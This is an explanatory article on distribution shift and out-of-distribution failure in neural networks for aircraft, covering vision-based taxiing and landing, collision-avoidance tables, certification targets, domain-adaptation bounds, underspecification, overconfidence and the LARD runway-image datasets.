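# Distribution Shift and Out-of-Distribution Failure in Neural Networks for Aircraft Control

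## What neural networks do aboard aircraft and what distribution shift means

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Engineers collect examples with known correct answers rather than writing rules for the task, and a training program adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to those answers. In aviation, researchers and manufacturers use neural networks to extract measurements from camera images, give collision-avoidance advice and fly some experimental aircraft. Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of situations in a network's training and test data and the mix that occurs in use. It matters because good results on the training and test data are weak evidence of how the network will perform in use, and because the output looks much the same whether or not the input resembles anything in the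 training data.

### One wrong distance, followed to the steering

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, studied a network used to keep a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, a small propeller aircraft, on the runway centreline while it taxis in the flight simulator X-Plane. The network takes an image from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the centreline. A simple formula then calculates the steering from these two numbers.

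In one run, which started about 110 metres along the runway in morning light, the network measured from a painted strip at the side of the runway as though the strip were the centreline. The aircraft steered towards the strip and left the runway. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the strip with a patch of runway colour and repeated the run, the aircraft taxied normally. It also taxied normally at night, when the strip was too dark to make out. (Darkness was no general cure. From a position farther along, near the left edge, the centreline itself was too dim at night, and the aircraft ran off there instead.)

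Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the steering formula and the equations of motion for this aircraft:

$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

$$p \leftarrow p + v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi$$

Here $p$ is the distance from the centreline in metres, $\theta$ the heading error and $\phi$ the steering angle (both in degrees), $v$ the taxi speed of 5 metres per second, $L$ the 5-metre distance between the front and back wheels, and $\Delta t$ the time step. The steering formula's only inputs are the network's estimates of $p$ and $\theta$.

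Suppose, with invented numbers, that the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, but the network measures from a parallel strip six metres to the right. The estimate is $p = -6$, six metres too far left, so the formula gives 4.4 degrees of right steering. If that holds for one second, the nose swings 4.4 degrees to the right and the aircraft starts to drift sideways at almost 0.4 metres per second. As it nears the strip, the estimated distance shrinks and the steering eases off. Within about twenty seconds, the formula, working correctly from a false measurement, has the aircraft rolling smoothly along the strip, six metres from the centreline, with an estimated error of zero.

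The network's output moves the aircraft and so changes the network's next input, forming a closed loop. The aircraft can recover from one bad image if the next good one steers it back, but errors can also build on each other. Chakraborty and Bansal found large errors when the aircraft was near the runway's edge with its nose pointing outwards, because less of the runway was then in view. Those errors produced unsafe steering where the aircraft had the least room for it. The danger of an error therefore depends on more than its size on a single image. In a 2024 follow-up, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal give the example of a vision error that is harmless in a stationary robot but could be catastrophic in a fast drone.

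### Where a network can sit

The taxiing network only estimates the aircraft's position and heading from sensor data. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a version that has about 100 layers and more than two million weights and passes both estimates to a classical controller. Separating the network from the controller makes faults easy to locate. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues gave the controller the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates, and every failure they retested disappeared.

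In collision avoidance, a network can replace a stored table of decisions. ACAS X, a family of systems developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), looks up its advice in large tables that engineers compute beforehand from a model of how encounters between aircraft unfold. A network that approximates these tables needs far less memory. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) discusses attempts to prove properties of such networks for ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft. The network's input is a handful of numbers rather than an image, and the table gives the intended answer at every entry, so engineers can check the network against the table. That check does not show whether the table suits encounters its designers did not model.

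The remaining place is in command of the control surfaces or motors. The step from measuring to commanding can be very short, as *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) illustrates with a much smaller taxiing network. Its last layer computes the two estimates as weighted sums of internal values $h$, that is, as $Wh + b$. The steering formula is another weighted sum, with coefficients $k$. One multiplication merges them:

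$$\phi = k(Wh + b) = (kW)h + kb$$

The merged network takes an image of 8 by 16 pixels and outputs rudder commands. Its arithmetic is equivalent to that of the separate parts, but the estimated distance from the centreline no longer appears explicitly, so it cannot be checked against a satellite-navigation receiver. Other networks are trained from the start to output commands, including commands for individual motors in some small drones.

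### Training, validation and test data

Developers normally divide their examples into three sets. The training program fits the weights to the training set. Developers use the validation set to make choices during development, such as which version of the network to keep. They use the test set only at the end, to estimate how often the finished network is wrong.

Test results depend partly on how the data is divided. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find the runway in images of a landing approach. They used 6,410 images of 22 runways for training, 1,458 images of 5 other runways for validation, and 2,212 images of 79 more for the nominal test set. They kept each runway in a single set because images of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have leaked information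 from training into validation. Gariel and colleagues ask that the sets at least come from separate flights, and would prefer that an independent party collect the final test data.

Gariel and colleagues state the goal that acceptable performance on the test data should imply acceptable performance in operation. Even with a well-kept test set, this holds only if the data encountered in operation resemble the test data.

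### Ways in which operation can differ

After engineers freeze the weights, $P(x)$, how often each input $x$ comes up, can still change in service. So can $P(y \mid x)$, which output $y$ is correct for a given input.

A runway's appearance can change while the network's correct output stays the same. A low sun, for example, adds glare and long shadows that change the pixels in the image. In the 2024 follow-up on taxiing, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal rendered three times of day and two kinds of sky, so a single aircraft position gives six different images. Dario and colleagues call this kind of change a covariate shift and include weather and sensor characteristics among its causes.

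Changed content means that the scene contains something the training images lacked, such as an unfamiliar runway marking. Dario and colleagues call this semantic shift. The line between changed content and changed appearance is not sharp. Fremont and colleagues traced failures of the taxiing network to dim light, a runway intersection and the aircraft's own shadow, and the shadow could count as either kind of change.

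A distribution can shift because familiar cases change in frequency, as when an airline opens new routes and once-rare cases become common. Suppose a network misplaces the runway on 0.1% of approaches to wide runways and 2% of approaches to narrow ones. If 95% of approaches are to wide runways, the overall error rate is about 0.2%. If the new routes reduce that share to half, the error rate rises to 1.05%, more than five times as high. The network hasn't changed and every approach is of a familiar kind, so a check that examines inputs one at a time would not detect the shift.

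*Changed aircraft behaviour.* Ice on the wings reduces lift and adds drag, and damage can make a control surface less effective. A network that commands the controls may then receive ordinary values for airspeed and pitch even though the correct response to them has changed, which is a shift in $P(y \mid x)$. A network that only measures position from images is largely unaffected by ice on the wings, although ice on the camera lens does affect it.

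An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single input unlike those the training data represent. A new runway marking may produce one, but the new route network does not necessarily produce any.

### Three sets of images that do not coincide

Saying that a network "works in daylight" could mean that its training data covered daylight, that its designers intended it for daylight, or that it gives accurate results in daylight. Designers list the intended conditions in an operational design domain (ODD). For their runway detector, Dario and colleagues specify clear daylight with no fog or rain, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, a distance between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles, a descent path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, and limits on sideways position and on the aircraft's attitude. A network's model scope is the set of inputs on which it is accurate enough.

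Four hypothetical images show how these come apart:

| Image | Like the training data? | Inside the ODD? | Network right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary runway, clear noon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unusually pale concrete runway, clear noon | No | Yes | Yes |
| Another ordinary runway, clear noon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ordinary runway in light fog | No | No | Yes |

The pale runway is a harmless OOD input. On the second ordinary runway, the network makes an error on familiar data, which screening for unfamiliar images would not catch. The network happens to be right in the fog, but its designers have not claimed that it will be.

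The ODD is the only one of the three that can be written down in full. Dario and colleagues point out that knowing the model scope exactly would require the true answer for every possible image. Training data also don't automatically fit an ODD. Judged on approach geometry alone, only 64% of the 12,212 training images they started from lay inside theirs, and they discarded the rest. Many ODDs, such as one that requires a dry runway in daylight, would admit the painted strip from the opening case, even though it is outside the model scope.

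### Silent failure and the one-in-a-billion target

When a radio receiver for landing guidance loses its signal, it normally marks its output as invalid, so a warning flag appears on the pilot's display and the autopilot can stop using the data. The taxiing network has no way to mark its output as invalid. It returns a distance and a heading for any grid of pixels, even a photograph of a hangar wall. A silent failure is a wrong output that looks normal and comes with no fault signal. Many networks produce a confidence score, but Dario and colleagues note that networks are often overconfident when they are wrong.

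Conventional sensors can also fail silently (a blocked airspeed probe can give a plausible but wrong speed), which is one reason aircraft carry several. Duplication helps much less with networks, because three copies with the same weights and the same view will give the same output for the painted strip.

For large airliners, regulators require the probability of a catastrophic failure condition to be of the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. Engineers expect such a condition to cause deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to accumulate a billion hours. A network that processes one image per second and is wrong on one in 10,000, a very good score on most image tasks, makes an error roughly every three hours. The two rates are not directly comparable, because most single errors do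 no damage and other equipment may catch many of the rest. But they differ by more than eight orders of magnitude, and the system as a whole has to make up that difference.

Because nobody can run a billion hours of tests before entry into service, much of the confidence in conventional software comes from disciplined development. Gariel and colleagues describe the central principle of DO-178, the standard for airborne software, which is that developers trace every line of code to a written requirement and every requirement to code. Reviewers can then see that each line has a purpose and that no requirement was forgotten. Engineers also examine how the software handles invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, according to *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* in Military and Aerospace Electronics.

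Engineers cannot trace a trained network's behaviour to individual requirements in its code. The code is a generic sequence of multiplications and additions that could equally be used to recognise runways or handwriting. The weights determine the behaviour, and no weight corresponds to a requirement such as "disregard side strips". Gariel and colleagues, who worked for the aviation company Xwing and so had an interest in solving this problem, compare a camera with a radar. Engineers can model each step of a radar detection from physics and combine the steps into an argument that the radar works. They have to judge a camera network as a whole, from its statistics on a dataset, so the argument is only as good as the match between that dataset and the conditions the network meets in service.

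### How far learned components have come

Very little machine learning flies aircraft in airline service. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* places it in flight planning, maintenance and inspection, not in flight-critical control. Experimental aircraft give it a larger role. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes*, from 2026, describes a Caravan flight on which a system from the start-up Merlin Labs, not yet certified, handled the radio with a language model and flew the approach to touchdown. But "AI" and "autonomous" are loose labels, and much of what they cover is conventional automation or could be. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 aircraft have Garmin's emergency landing system, Autoland. It was first certified in 2020, five years before the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed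 its first AI rules, and its spread is not evidence that regulators have accepted learned flight control. Reliable Robotics has flight-tested equipment that helps uncrewed aircraft avoid other traffic. AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* reports that the equipment is built around ACAS X, which does not by itself imply a neural network. Military programmes are moving faster, but it is similarly unclear how much of their software is learned. Dassault announced in September 2026 that it had flown two AI algorithms on a Rafale fighter, according to Shephard Media's *Rafale AI trials highlight shift towards operational fighter testbeds*. In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that uncrewed US jets had flown in formation and carried out air-combat tactics under Shield AI's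 Hivemind software, but this description leaves open which functions engineers trained and which they programmed. The US Air Force wants 500 such aircraft ready for combat by 2032, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*.

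## Theory: why accuracy holds only near the training data

An error rate is always a rate over some mix of cases. Let $P$ be the mix of inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$ in the developers' data, $f(x)$ the network's output, and $\ell$ a loss, which is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. (For a network that measures distance, "wrong" might mean more than a metre off.) The expected error under $P$ is

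$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

Testers estimate the expected loss $R_P(f)$ by drawing cases from $P$ that the training program did not use and averaging the loss. The average approaches $R_P(f)$ as the test set grows, though measuring rare errors requires very large test sets. If the aircraft meets a different mix of cases $Q$, the relevant expected loss is $R_Q(f)$, and more test cases from $P$ only make the estimate of $R_P(f)$ more precise.

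### When a rare kind of case becomes common

For a more extreme version of the narrow-runway example, take an invented network that errs on 0.1% of familiar runways and on 50% of a rare kind, say runways with a painted side strip. If the rare kind makes up a share $r$ of all cases, the total error is

$$R = (1-r)\times 0.001 + r\times 0.5$$

The total is 0.15% when $r$ is 0.1%, as in the test set. On a route where the rare kind makes up 20% of flights, the total is about 10%, or 67 times as high.

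This is hard to see from the test set. About two of the 2,000 test images show a side strip, and the network makes about three errors in total, one of them on a side strip. An engineer looking at those three errors has no particular reason to suspect that the network fails half the time on side strips. There is also a 13.5% chance that the test set contains no side strips.

Testers who know how the mix has changed can correct for it. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the old and new probabilities of input $x$, and $\ell(x)$ is the loss on it, then

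$$R_Q(f) = \sum_x q(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x)$$

Weighting each old test case by $q(x)/p(x)$ gives an estimate for the new mix, as long as the correct answer for each input hasn't changed. In the example, each rare image gets a weight of 0.2/0.001, or 200, and each familiar image gets a weight of about 0.8.

If the test set has two rare images and the network gets one of them wrong, the weighted estimate is about 10%, which is correct. But a quarter of the time the network gets both right, and the estimate falls to 0.08%. Another quarter of the time it gets both wrong, and the estimate rises to about 20%. The estimate depends almost entirely on two images. If the old data have no such images, there is nothing to multiply by 200, and if they could never have contained any, $p(x)$ is zero and the weight is undefined. Developers who apply the same weights during training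 run into the same problem.

### A bound on error under new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, avoid the ratio of probabilities and compare the two mixes through unlabelled samples. Their theorem covers classifiers with two possible outputs, so imagine a network that only reports whether the aircraft is left or right of the centreline. $S$ stands for the training conditions, $T$ for the new ones, and $\mathcal{H}$ for the family of classifiers that the training program could return. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $h$ in the family satisfies

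$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\,\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda$$

- $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the error under the new conditions, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error under the training conditions, which an ordinary test set estimates.
- $\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is the divergence between $m'$ unlabelled images from each set of conditions. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of the old images and some share of the new ones. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those shares that any pair produces.
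- The square root is an allowance for finite samples. It grows with $d$, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way.
- $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single classifier in the family achieves.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. On new images, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree more often on new images than on old ones by at most half the true divergence. On old images, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound, with the square root term accounting for the difference between the true and measured divergence.

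Measuring $\lambda$ requires images from the new conditions labelled with the correct answers. Suppose a knock shifts the camera sideways on its mount. The images look much as they did before, so the measured divergence is close to zero, but some views that used to come from left of the centreline now come from the right of it. No function of the image alone can be correct both before and after the knock, so $\lambda$ is large.

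For most changes of airport, $\lambda$ is probably small, since a pilot can find the centreline at both. The bound is still far too loose to estimate a large network's error rate. If the family is flexible enough to tell the two airports' images apart perfectly, half the divergence is 1, and the bound allows an error of 100%. The sample term is also too large. With a VC dimension of two million, roughly the number of weights in the taxiing network, that term alone would stay above 1 until there were about 1.4 billion images from each airport. Engineers can still use the theorem as a list of what must be true for accuracy to carry over.

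### Equal test scores, different networks

Training data often fit many different rules equally well. Suppose that on every training runway a painted strip runs 6 metres to the right of the centreline. An image then shows two things: $c$, the sideways distance from the aircraft to the centreline, and $s$, the distance to the strip. Consider the family of estimates

$$\hat c = (1-b)\,c + b\,(s-6)$$

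On the training runways $s = c+6$, so every value of $b$ gives the correct estimate. On a runway where the strip is 10 metres out, the estimate is wrong by $4b$ metres, so a network with $b=0$ is still correct but one with $b=1$ is off by 4 metres. No test on the original runways can distinguish these two networks, and which one the developers get may depend on the random numbers used to start training.

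D'Amour, Heller and colleagues called this underspecification and measured it in working systems in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its rank on the corrupted ones.

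The same thing happened with a new sensor. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in retinal photographs, then tested them on a type of camera missing from the training data. Accuracy varied more among the copies on that camera than on the standard test set. The new camera's sample had only 287 images, but their statistical check suggested that its small size alone did not explain the difference.

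A network can also depend on an incidental cue because the cue improves its score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer network that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged to be cancerous. The ink carried information that the skin did not, so the best-scoring network had to use it. Retraining with a new seed would not reveal this defect, because every high-scoring copy would share it. In the strip example, by contrast, copies with different values of $b$ would give different outputs as soon as the strip moved.

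Valentin (2022) attributes the difficulty to the fact that deep learning captures statistical dependencies between inputs and outputs, without a concise set of underlying principles. The main example in the paper, *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, is measuring an aircraft's position on a runway.

### Why nothing signals the failure

The taxiing network returns a distance for any image. A range check would catch an estimate of 400 metres on a 50-metre runway, but not a wrong estimate of 6 metres.

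Classifiers do attach a confidence to each output, but it can rise as the input gets stranger. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Within a region, each class's score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, $f_k(x) = v_k\cdot x + a_k$. The network then converts the scores into confidences:

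$$\text{confidence in class } k = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(x)}}$$

If the input is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, it eventually enters one region and stays there, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. From then on, the gaps between the scores grow in proportion to $\alpha$, and the exponentials turn a growing gap into near-certainty. With two classes and a gap of $0.5\alpha$, confidence rises from 62% at $\alpha=1$ to 99.3% at $\alpha=10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha=20$, even though scaling the input adds no evidence for either class.

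The theorem requires every layer to be piecewise linear, which covers ReLU, leaky ReLU, convolutions and the usual kinds of pooling. No two classes may have identical weights $v_k$ within a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider almost certain to hold in a normally trained network. The result holds for almost every direction, with possible exceptions of zero total probability. The inputs must also be able to grow without limit, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded.

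Image classifiers can still be highly confident on inputs unlike their training data. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, had an average confidence of 95% on its test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on smoothed random noise. Hein and colleagues also scaled up the pixel values of noise images until confidence reached 99.9%, then clipped the values to the valid range. Confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of the images.

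They also trained networks to give low confidence on noise. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on noise fell to 10%, the level of a blind guess among ten classes, with no loss of accuracy. But its average confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs showing different objects. Training a network to give low confidence on one kind of unfamiliar input therefore does not necessarily lower its confidence on another.

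### How errors compound in a closed loop

In a closed loop, the network's own commands, as well as outside causes, can change the conditions it operates in. The standard analysis of how the commands do this concerns imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's commands from recorded runs.

Suppose a run has $T$ steps, each step spent off the taxi line costs 1, and the expert never strays. On the views that the expert encounters, the network gives a wrong command with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. In the worst case, one wrong command takes the aircraft somewhere the expert never went, and the network, with no examples of how to get back, stays lost. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs the remaining $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected cost is at most

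$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is only an average over the run, the mistakes could all fall on the first step, and the bound becomes $T^2\varepsilon$. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves this bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that the cost does grow quadratically on some problems.

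The growth becomes linear if the network's error rate is $\varepsilon$ on the states it reaches itself. The bound is $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong command can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues propose a procedure called DAgger to obtain such a network. Developers train a first network on the expert's runs, let it steer, and record the states it reaches. The expert labels each state with the right command, and the developers add the labelled states to the data, retrain and repeat. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, one of them a racing game.

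Suppose an aircraft taxis for 100 seconds at ten commands a second, so $T=1{,}000$, and $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000. With no recovery, about one run in ten goes wrong, and the expected cost is 48 steps per run, against a quadratic bound of 100. If the expert can always steer back within two seconds, $u$ is 20 and the linear bound is 2 steps. Doubling the length of the run raises the quadratic bound to 400 and the linear bound to 4. The comparison somewhat favors DAgger, because its network must also learn to recover from its own mistakes, which is harder, so its $\varepsilon$ may be higher. Even at ten times the error rate, the linear bound for the 100-second run is 20.

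Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, later showed that plain copying, with no further help from the expert, can achieve linear growth in error if training uses a loss based on the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the expert's command. Their result for deterministic experts assumes that the network can represent the expert exactly and uses the same weights at every step.

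That argument works best for a choice among separate options. Rudder angle is continuous, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. An error that grows by 5% per step is 131 times as large after 100 steps, which turns a hundredth of a degree into 1.3 degrees. This happens because the recorded runs may be consistent with two different vehicles, each needing corrections that would destabilise the other. A smooth, deterministic copy of the expert cannot suit both. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually did better than any of the learned controllers.

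This is a worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid it. Errors stay limited if the expert's runs cover the possible states widely enough. In simulation, errors also grew more slowly when the network used action chunking, which means committing to short sequences of commands. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that adding random noise to the expert's commands during data collection is enough to limit the errors, so the expert need not label the network's own mistakes. For an aircraft, this means deliberately flying with small errors, which is easier to arrange in a simulator.

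All of these results depend on the environment staying the same. Training on data from the network's own drift at one airport in clear weather protects against drift in those conditions, but the earlier problems return on a new runway.

### What broad pretraining changes

The best reason to think the theory is too pessimistic is that large models do much better on unfamiliar images than small ones. Developers first train such a model on a very large general dataset (pretraining), then adjust it to the task with a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning). D'Amour and colleagues compared their ResNet-50 copies with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on the JFT-300M dataset. ObjectNet, in the last row, contains images of everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

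| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | BiT accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 55.5% |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 46.2% |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |

These gains are large, and current models probably do better, since the figures date from 2020. BiT is larger than ResNet-50 and trained on broader data, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the data. But underspecification persisted. On images with altered contrast, accuracy varied more between copies of BiT (a standard deviation of 1.9 points) than between copies of ResNet-50 (0.8 points), even though all the BiT copies started from the same pretrained weights.

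Some of what looks like generalisation may also come from training on similar images. A huge collection of photographs probably includes blurred and badly lit ones, so $p(x)$ is no longer zero for them. This helps when an aircraft's images are blurred, but it gives no assurance about a runway marking or sensor fault that the collection lacks, and developers can rarely list everything a general collection contains. Naming the object in a photograph is also easier than measuring a distance to within a metre.

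Suppose pretraining cut the invented network's error on side strips from 50% to 5%. On the route where side strips make up 20% of flights, total error would fall from about 10% to about 1.1%. On the original test set, it would fall only from 0.15% to 0.105%, or from about three errors in 2,000 images to about two. The developers would need labelled images of side strips to find out whether pretraining had helped.

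## Experiments on landing images: new airports and new image sources

Developers can use labelled runway images to measure how far accuracy falls under a particular change, instead of bounding the drop in theory. They train a network on one group of images, test it on a group that differs in a known way, such as images of other airports or from another rendering program, and compare the scores. Landing suits this kind of experiment because runway markings are standardised and software can calculate the correct answer for any synthetic image from the positions of the camera and the runway's corners.

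### From pixels to a position

*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) divides vision-based landing into three stages, following a design by the Swiss company Daedalean. A network first finds the runway in the image and draws a box around it. A second stage crops the image around the box and locates the runway's four corners. Conventional software then uses geometry to calculate the aircraft's position and attitude from the corners.

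The last stage can turn a very small error in the image into a large one on the map. A runway of width $W$ at distance $D$ appears $w = fW/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. For an image 1,024 pixels across that covers 60 degrees, $f$ is about 887, so a 45-metre runway 6 kilometres away is less than 7 pixels wide. If the software works out the distance from that width, an error of $\delta w$ pixels gives a distance error of roughly

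$$\delta D \approx \frac{D^2}{fW}\,\delta w$$

A one-pixel error in the measured width then changes the estimated distance by about 900 metres at 6 kilometres, 225 metres at 3 kilometres and 25 metres at 1 kilometre. A real system uses more than the width, and a camera with four times as many pixels across the same view would quarter these figures. The calculation also needs the true width $W$ from a database, because a wide runway far away and a narrow one nearby can look the same to a single camera.

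*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a Daedalean system whose second network estimates six quantities, including the angle between the runway's two sidelines in the image. The system uses these instead of the runway's corners because trees can hide a corner, and a small error in a corner's position can cause a large error in altitude.

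### The LARD datasets

LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is a public dataset first released in 2023. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues built it because they knew of no public collection of runway images taken from the front of an aircraft (*LARD*, 2025). The training set has 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways at 16 airports, all rendered with Google Earth Studio. The test set includes 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways at 40 other airports. The dataset has only 103 labelled frames from real landings because labelling real footage by hand is slow. Its ODD has the same limits on distance and descent path as the one Dario and colleagues used for their runway detector.

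*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 260 of the world's busiest airports and five image sources. Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps are virtual globes, which drape satellite photographs over a model of the ground. The other two sources, X-Plane and Flight Simulator, are flight simulators. The new ODD covers positions from 6,000 to 280 metres before the start of the runway, within 3 degrees to either side, on a descent path of 1.8 to 5.2 degrees. It allows up to 30 degrees of roll far from the runway but only 10 degrees near it. The runway must have the block of stripes pilots call a piano, and the weather must be clear.

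All five sources use the same file of camera positions, so they render the same views. With about 980 runways and 30 views of each, this should give about 147,000 images. Bougacha and colleagues discarded faulty images, leaving about 110,000. Some of the discarded images showed views that could never occur in flight, such as from below ground, and others had badly degraded or missing runway markings. Removing the latter makes sense if the fault lies in the satellite picture, but real markings also wear away, and the cleaned test set has fewer images that resemble worn markings.

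The same coordinates can mark points a few metres apart in different image sources, which is enough to make a label useless, so Bougacha and colleagues measured the runway corners separately in each source. They trained a network on 500 hand-labelled overhead images of "pianos", the striped markings at runway thresholds, and used it to find the rest. Any consistent error in that network would affect both the training and test labels, so test scores would not reveal it.

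### Why the split is by airport

Bougacha and colleagues assigned about half the airports to training and half to testing to keep near-identical images from appearing in both sets, a leak that Dario and colleagues also guarded against. For the Daedalean flight data, Balduzzi and colleagues recorded six images a second on real approaches of about 90 seconds, or roughly 540 images per approach. If a random 85% of those went into the training set, about 98% of the remaining images would have at least one neighbour there, taken a sixth of a second earlier or later.

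Splitting the images by runway would still leak data between the training and test sets. At Toulouse, runways 14R and 32L are the same strip of asphalt approached from opposite ends, and the parallel strip can appear in the same images.

The split also changes how much evidence the test set contains. LARD 2.0 has tens of thousands of test images but only about 130 test airports. If a network fails on a feature that 1% of airports have, there is a 27% chance that none of the 130 has it. Rendering more views of the same airports would not reduce that chance.

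### Changing the image source

To find out how much the image source matters, Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven copies of YOLOv11, a standard object detector, with identical settings. Five trained on a single source each, five on every source but one, and one on all five. The researchers scored each copy by mean average precision (mAP), which combines the share of runways the network finds with the share of its predicted boxes that are correct. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least a set fraction of the total area the two cover.

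On the combined test images from all sources, the detector trained on every source did best, though most of the detectors trained on all but one source came close. The detectors trained on a single source varied widely. The one trained on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others, which Bougacha and colleagues attribute to overfitting to X-Plane's runway models and textures. The ArcGIS and Bing Maps detectors each did fairly well on the other source's images, as both sources lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain, but less well on images from Flight Simulator and Google Earth Studio. Google Earth Studio, which combines satellite pictures with three-dimensional buildings, was the best single source to train on.

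Part of the advantage of training on all five sources comes from the design of the test. Four of the five sources in the combined test set are new to a single-source detector, one is new to a detector trained on four sources, and none is new to the detector trained on all five. The five-source detector also had about five times as much training data as a single-source detector. The results for each source are more informative. In one exception to the general pattern, the detector trained without Google Earth Studio did better on Flight Simulator images than the detector trained on all five sources, so adding a source does not always improve results on the others.

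The X-Plane result is the most useful one for interpreting other studies, because many experiments use a single simulator, like the one in which a taxiing network followed a painted strip in X-Plane images. A good score in one simulator is weak evidence of how a network will perform on images from a different renderer, even when the airports, angles and weather are similar.

### Near the edge of the ODD

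The ODD's limits are exact numbers, but the runway looks almost the same on either side of them. Bougacha and colleagues labelled a runway "Extended ODD" if some angle or distance was outside its normal range but within twice the limit. They then trained two copies of YOLOv8, an earlier version of the detector, one with only runways inside the ODD as targets and the other with Extended ODD runways included as well. The scores below require 50% overlap.

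| Training targets | mAP, runways inside the ODD | mAP, both kinds | Extended ODD runways found, of 8,178 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the ODD only | 96.7% | 90.8% | 4,632 |
| Both kinds | 87.0% | 96.7% | 7,808 |

Much of the apparent drop in accuracy to 87.0% inside the ODD comes from the scoring, which counts a correct box around an Extended ODD runway as a false alarm. Bougacha and colleagues therefore also calculated a score that accepts whichever Extended ODD runways give the best result. On that measure, the two detectors are almost equal, at 96.5% and 96.9%.

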